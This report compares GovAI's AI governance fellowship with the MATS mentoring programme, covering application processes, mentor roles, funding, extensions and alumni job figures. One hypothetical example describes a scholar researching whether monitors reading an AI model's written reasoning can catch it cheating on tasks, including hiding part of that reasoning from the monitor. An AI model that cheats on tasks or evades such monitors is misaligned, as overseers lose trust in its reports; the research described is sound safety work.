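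GovAI may soon have more reason to follow up the people it rejects. In autumn 2026 it advertised for a programme manager to test new routes into the field, including for "promising candidates we currently turn away". Some of those candidates presumably go to ERA, IAPS or a similar programme instead. Comparing them with fellows would show what GovAI adds beyond the next-best fellowship. That effect is smaller than GovAI's benefit over no fellowship, but knowing it is probably more useful to a funder choosing between programmes.

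## How the model compares with MATS

MATS is a mainly technical mentoring programme. Like GovAI's fellowship, it lasts about three months and employs research managers, but it usually gives the mentor more say over the topic. People apply to MATS to work with particular mentors, whereas fellows on GovAI's Research Track join the programme first and choose a topic after they arrive.

### How MATS works

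MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is an independent programme based mainly in Berkeley, California, with a second office in London. It calls its participants both scholars and fellows, and they are unrelated to GovAI's Research Scholars. In 2026 MATS began moving to three cohorts a year. The autumn cohort lasted ten weeks and finished on 4 December, and the next will last twelve weeks from 19 January 2027.

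The summer cohort was the largest so far, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, so the number of scholars per mentor has fallen from about three to 1.2. Several mentors often share a project, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that each scholar has a mentor almost to themselves.

Applicants start with a general form and a 20-minute reasoning test, and choose one or more of seven tracks, such as empirical research, theory, biosecurity, or policy and governance. Those who get through apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants to the empirical track must first pass tests of research judgement and technical skill, including three to five hours of coding. Mentors then read the applications to their own streams, often hold interviews or set further tests, and rank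 the people they want. Applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide on offers. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

The mentor also decides how much choice a scholar gets. MATS's *Autumn 2026*, which lists that cohort's streams, includes at least four arrangements:

- The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction of the project and leave the scholar to decide how to carry it out.
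- In a stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens, scholars pick from a short list.
- Mentors from Anthropic pitch projects at the start, and scholars can pitch their own. Scholars then have about a week to try projects out before stating their preferences.
- One biosecurity mentor gives scholars wide latitude to propose a project, subject to the mentor's agreement.

Another stream has a much longer trial period. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) advertised a five-week online exploration phase with Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models. About 32 people would take part, and about eight would continue to the twelve-week programme. Those eight would have had more time to explore than GovAI's fellows do, but they would have had to compete for their places.

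MATS says scholars should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, but the hour is evidently not a firm minimum. Some mentors in the autumn list offer 30 to 60 minutes, and *What I Like About MATS and Research Management*, a personal blog post, gives 30 minutes a week as the default. Scholars at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group, often get two or three hours.

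According to the same post, scholars and mentors discuss only the research, and research managers provide one-to-one support. The managers meet most scholars and mentors weekly, help with stalled projects and comment on research plans. In its guide for summer applicants, MATS (2026) also lists productivity coaching, career advice and help with conference submissions. The job is much the same at GovAI.

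The two programmes differ more in what they pay for. Each MATS scholar in the winter 2027 cohort gets $24,000 of computing resources, twice the summer 2026 budget, as well as free housing and a stipend of $19,200. GovAI offers no computing budget in its winter call, though most policy projects wouldn't need one.

MATS also offers a funded extension of six to twelve months after the first three months. Scholars need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their work without knowing whose it is. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply for the extension, and about 75% of all scholars continue. If both figures describe the same cohorts, nearly all scholars apply. MATS estimates that the extension makes up around 60% of the time scholars spend in the programme.

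GovAI does not offer a general extension to the fellowship. Fellows can apply for separate posts, such as a year as a Research Scholar. GovAI also has a one-year Entrepreneur-in-Residence post for people starting an organisation, with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. But a fellow with a half-finished paper in week twelve would usually have to finish it in their own time or persuade a new employer to let them work on it.

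| | GovAI Research Track | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The fellow, with advice from the supervisor | Varies by mentor, from assigned projects to the scholar's own proposal |
| When the pairing happens | Before the fellow settles on a question | Usually at admission; in the Anthropic stream, in week two, together with the project |
| What the supervisor or mentor supplies | Feedback on the fellow's project | Feedback and a research agenda, often a project, sometimes shared infrastructure |
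| Usual product | Report, white paper, article, op-ed or blog post | Research plan and a presentation, often followed by a paper |
| Audience | People working on AI governance, including policymakers | Mainly AI safety researchers; also officials and companies for policy projects |
| Support afterwards | Career advice, contacts and separate one-year posts | Funded extension for about three-quarters of scholars |

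### Joining a mentor's experiments or choosing a policy question

In a hypothetical example, a MATS scholar in the Anthropic stream wants to know whether people can read an AI model's written reasoning to catch it cheating. In the first week, the scholar hears a researcher pitch a project on this and tries it out. In the second week, MATS assigns the scholar to the project, and the researcher who pitched it becomes the primary mentor.

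If the mentor's group already has tasks on which models tend to cheat, and code to score the results, the scholar can change one thing and rerun the experiment. For example, they might hide half of the reasoning from the monitor and have a first result within days. Building the tasks and scoring code from scratch could easily take a month. These timings are guesses, but the stream's mentors generally share infrastructure. Its scholars usually become first or joint first author of a paper, often after further funding.

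The disadvantage is that the scholar depends on the mentor for more than advice. The primary mentor is the main decision-maker on the project's key milestones, and the scholar needs a mentor's endorsement for the extension. A scholar who thinks the experiment measures the wrong thing therefore has a reason to keep quiet. If the mentor loses interest in the question, the scholar may be left with results that nobody plans to build on. The scholar could also become good at running experiments without learning which ones are worth running, although MATS expects much more autonomy during the extension.

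A lawyer who joins GovAI might spend two weeks reading and talking to people, then decide to write about whether companies should have to tell regulators about powerful AI systems they use internally but haven't released. The lawyer may know more about disclosure law than the supervisor does. Choosing the topic gives the lawyer practice in distinguishing questions that regulators need answered from those that are merely interesting. By the end, the lawyer has a subject of their own to discuss in job interviews.

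But the lawyer might discover in week six that officials have already drafted rules that settle the matter. That would leave six weeks, the remaining half of the fellowship, to find and answer a new question. A supervisor who had set the topic from their own current work would probably have known about the draft.

Beginners probably make this kind of mistake often. *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher*, a post by someone most familiar with AI governance, tells new researchers that "all your project ideas are bad". It recommends that they work like start-ups, which test a minimal version of a product, get feedback and change it, dramatically if necessary.

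*My reflections on doing a research fellowship* describes one way to do this. The writer, who was working on a governance question, sent experts in AI governance and law a document that took 15 to 20 minutes to read, then discussed their comments with a mentor at weekly meetings. The writer called these meetings "absolutely central" to the experience. A research manager checked the writer's process and use of time. If the lawyer had sent a two-page outline to a few officials in week two, one of them might have mentioned the draft rules a month earlier. GovAI's two weeks of exploration are long enough for this, but only if fellows show people their ideas before they feel ready.

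Some people prefer less choice. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, by a participant in MATS's fourth programme, in summer 2023, describes scholars who wavered at the start because they had expected more direction from their mentors. Others wanted more autonomy but seemed to have received a ready-made project. Some mentors wanted engineers to implement their experiments, while others wanted people who could find their own research direction, and not all made clear which they wanted. These are one person's impressions of an older cohort, but they suggest that mismatched expectations can cause trouble whoever chooses the research question.

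Hiring patterns favour projects set by mentors, at least in technical research. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from around January 2026, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that MATS had asked 31 senior people at AI safety organisations what kinds of researchers they needed. Most of the demand was for "iterators", who advance an existing line of research through experiments. Organisations rarely hired "connectors", who come up with new research agendas, partly because people who are good at this tend to be running organisations already. Scholars who spend three months on a mentor's experiments are therefore practising the work that most of these employers need.

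This could change as AI does more of the work. Kidd expected coding tools to lower the technical skill needed to contribute, and thought people who can manage others would become the most sought after. If experiments become easy to run, knowing which ones to run should also become more valuable, which would strengthen the case for letting beginners choose. That last step is an inference Kidd did not make. The interviews also covered only technical teams.

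### Policy research at MATS

MATS takes policy scholars as well as technical ones, so the difference between the programmes is not simply that technical researchers get their questions from mentors while governance researchers choose their own. MATS's *Policy and Governance* covers topics such as export controls, AI audits and ways to check compliance with international agreements. Scholars produce policy memos, regulatory comments, technical specifications or academic papers for readers including regulators, standards bodies and AI companies' governance teams. GovAI fellows could produce much of the same work.

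Policy mentors at MATS, like the technical ones, set projects in several ways. In a stream on how AI could gradually deprive people of economic power, the mentors offer three projects, and applicants either sharpen one or propose their own. The mentors want people to pursue their own research taste, but they have to approve the project and may ask for changes if it strays too far. They also expect work to comment on every week. This stream's approach is close to GovAI's, except that the scholar needs an idea before being admitted. A mentor on military uses of AI discusses ideas with the scholar or provides a list, and another, who works on dangerous AI capabilities, may assign a project.

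GovAI and partner organisations now pitch the projects on GovAI's Applied Track, so a fellow who builds internal software for a partner may have less say over the task than a MATS policy scholar has over a paper. The two programmes also share some mentors, as MATS lists GovAI among the organisations its mentors come from.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that governance made up about 10% of MATS at the time and that the share had barely changed in two years. He gave GovAI's existence as one reason the share was small, saying that "for governance, there's always been a bigger fish". If the share was still the same in summer 2026, about a dozen of MATS's 120 scholars worked on governance, compared with the 60 to 70 fellows GovAI plans for each season.

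Another reason was that the 20 to 40 experts who help MATS choose mentors had rated governance researchers relatively low. Kidd thought good governance research was harder to do, partly because it is less clear which work would lead to action, but acknowledged that people with their own governance agendas would disagree. If Kidd is right, GovAI's fellows are more likely than most technical scholars to pick a poor research question, but they also have more to gain from learning to pick a good one.

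A better explanation for GovAI's approach may be that policy researchers have less to share. A technical scholar who ignores the mentor's agenda may lose access to months of code and data, while a policy fellow mostly loses some of the supervisor's expertise, which other people can often supply in conversation. GovAI also admits people from many professions, and no supervisor's agenda would suit a lawyer, an economist and a journalist equally well. GovAI hasn't given these reasons, but they fit the kind of work its fellows do.

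### MATS's alumni figures

In late 2026 MATS stated on its website that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 were working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". It doesn't say how many people it traced, when it did so or how it defined this work. An earlier figure, for alumni who graduated before 2025, was 80%. The new figure adds scholars who finished in 2025 and have had less time to find work, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that scholars now do worse.

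Kidd also said that 80% of the 446 people who had been through the programme by around January 2026 had permanent jobs in AI safety. Kidd then said that some of that 80% were independent researchers living on grants, which few people would call a permanent job.

The last alumni survey that MATS reported in detail is older but much clearer. In early to mid-2024, 72 people answered, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, 78% in total. The share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those who didn't answer were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

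An unsigned analysis, hosted outside the programme's website, covers a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents. In its table, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor. But its text ranks contacts and CVs ahead of skills, so the analysis is a poor guide to which benefit mattered most.

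These figures don't show whether MATS or GovAI is better at launching careers. GovAI's 60% includes only longer-term governance roles. In the 2024 survey, MATS's figure is 78% if independent researchers are included, which is higher than GovAI's, and 49% if they are excluded, which is lower. Even the 49% includes interns, whom GovAI would presumably class as temporary.

The two programmes also admit different people and send them into different job markets. Kidd put MATS's acceptance rate at about 7% of those who completed applications to particular streams, against less than 0.5% for GovAI, though GovAI's rate counts everyone who submitted a first application. On the technical side, Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year. An equally good programme would have a lower placement rate in a field that was hiring more slowly.

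The extension also complicates the timing of the comparison. A year after the main phase, a MATS scholar on a twelve-month extension would still be doing AI safety research funded by the programme, whereas a GovAI fellow would have had to find a longer-term job by then to be part of the 60%.
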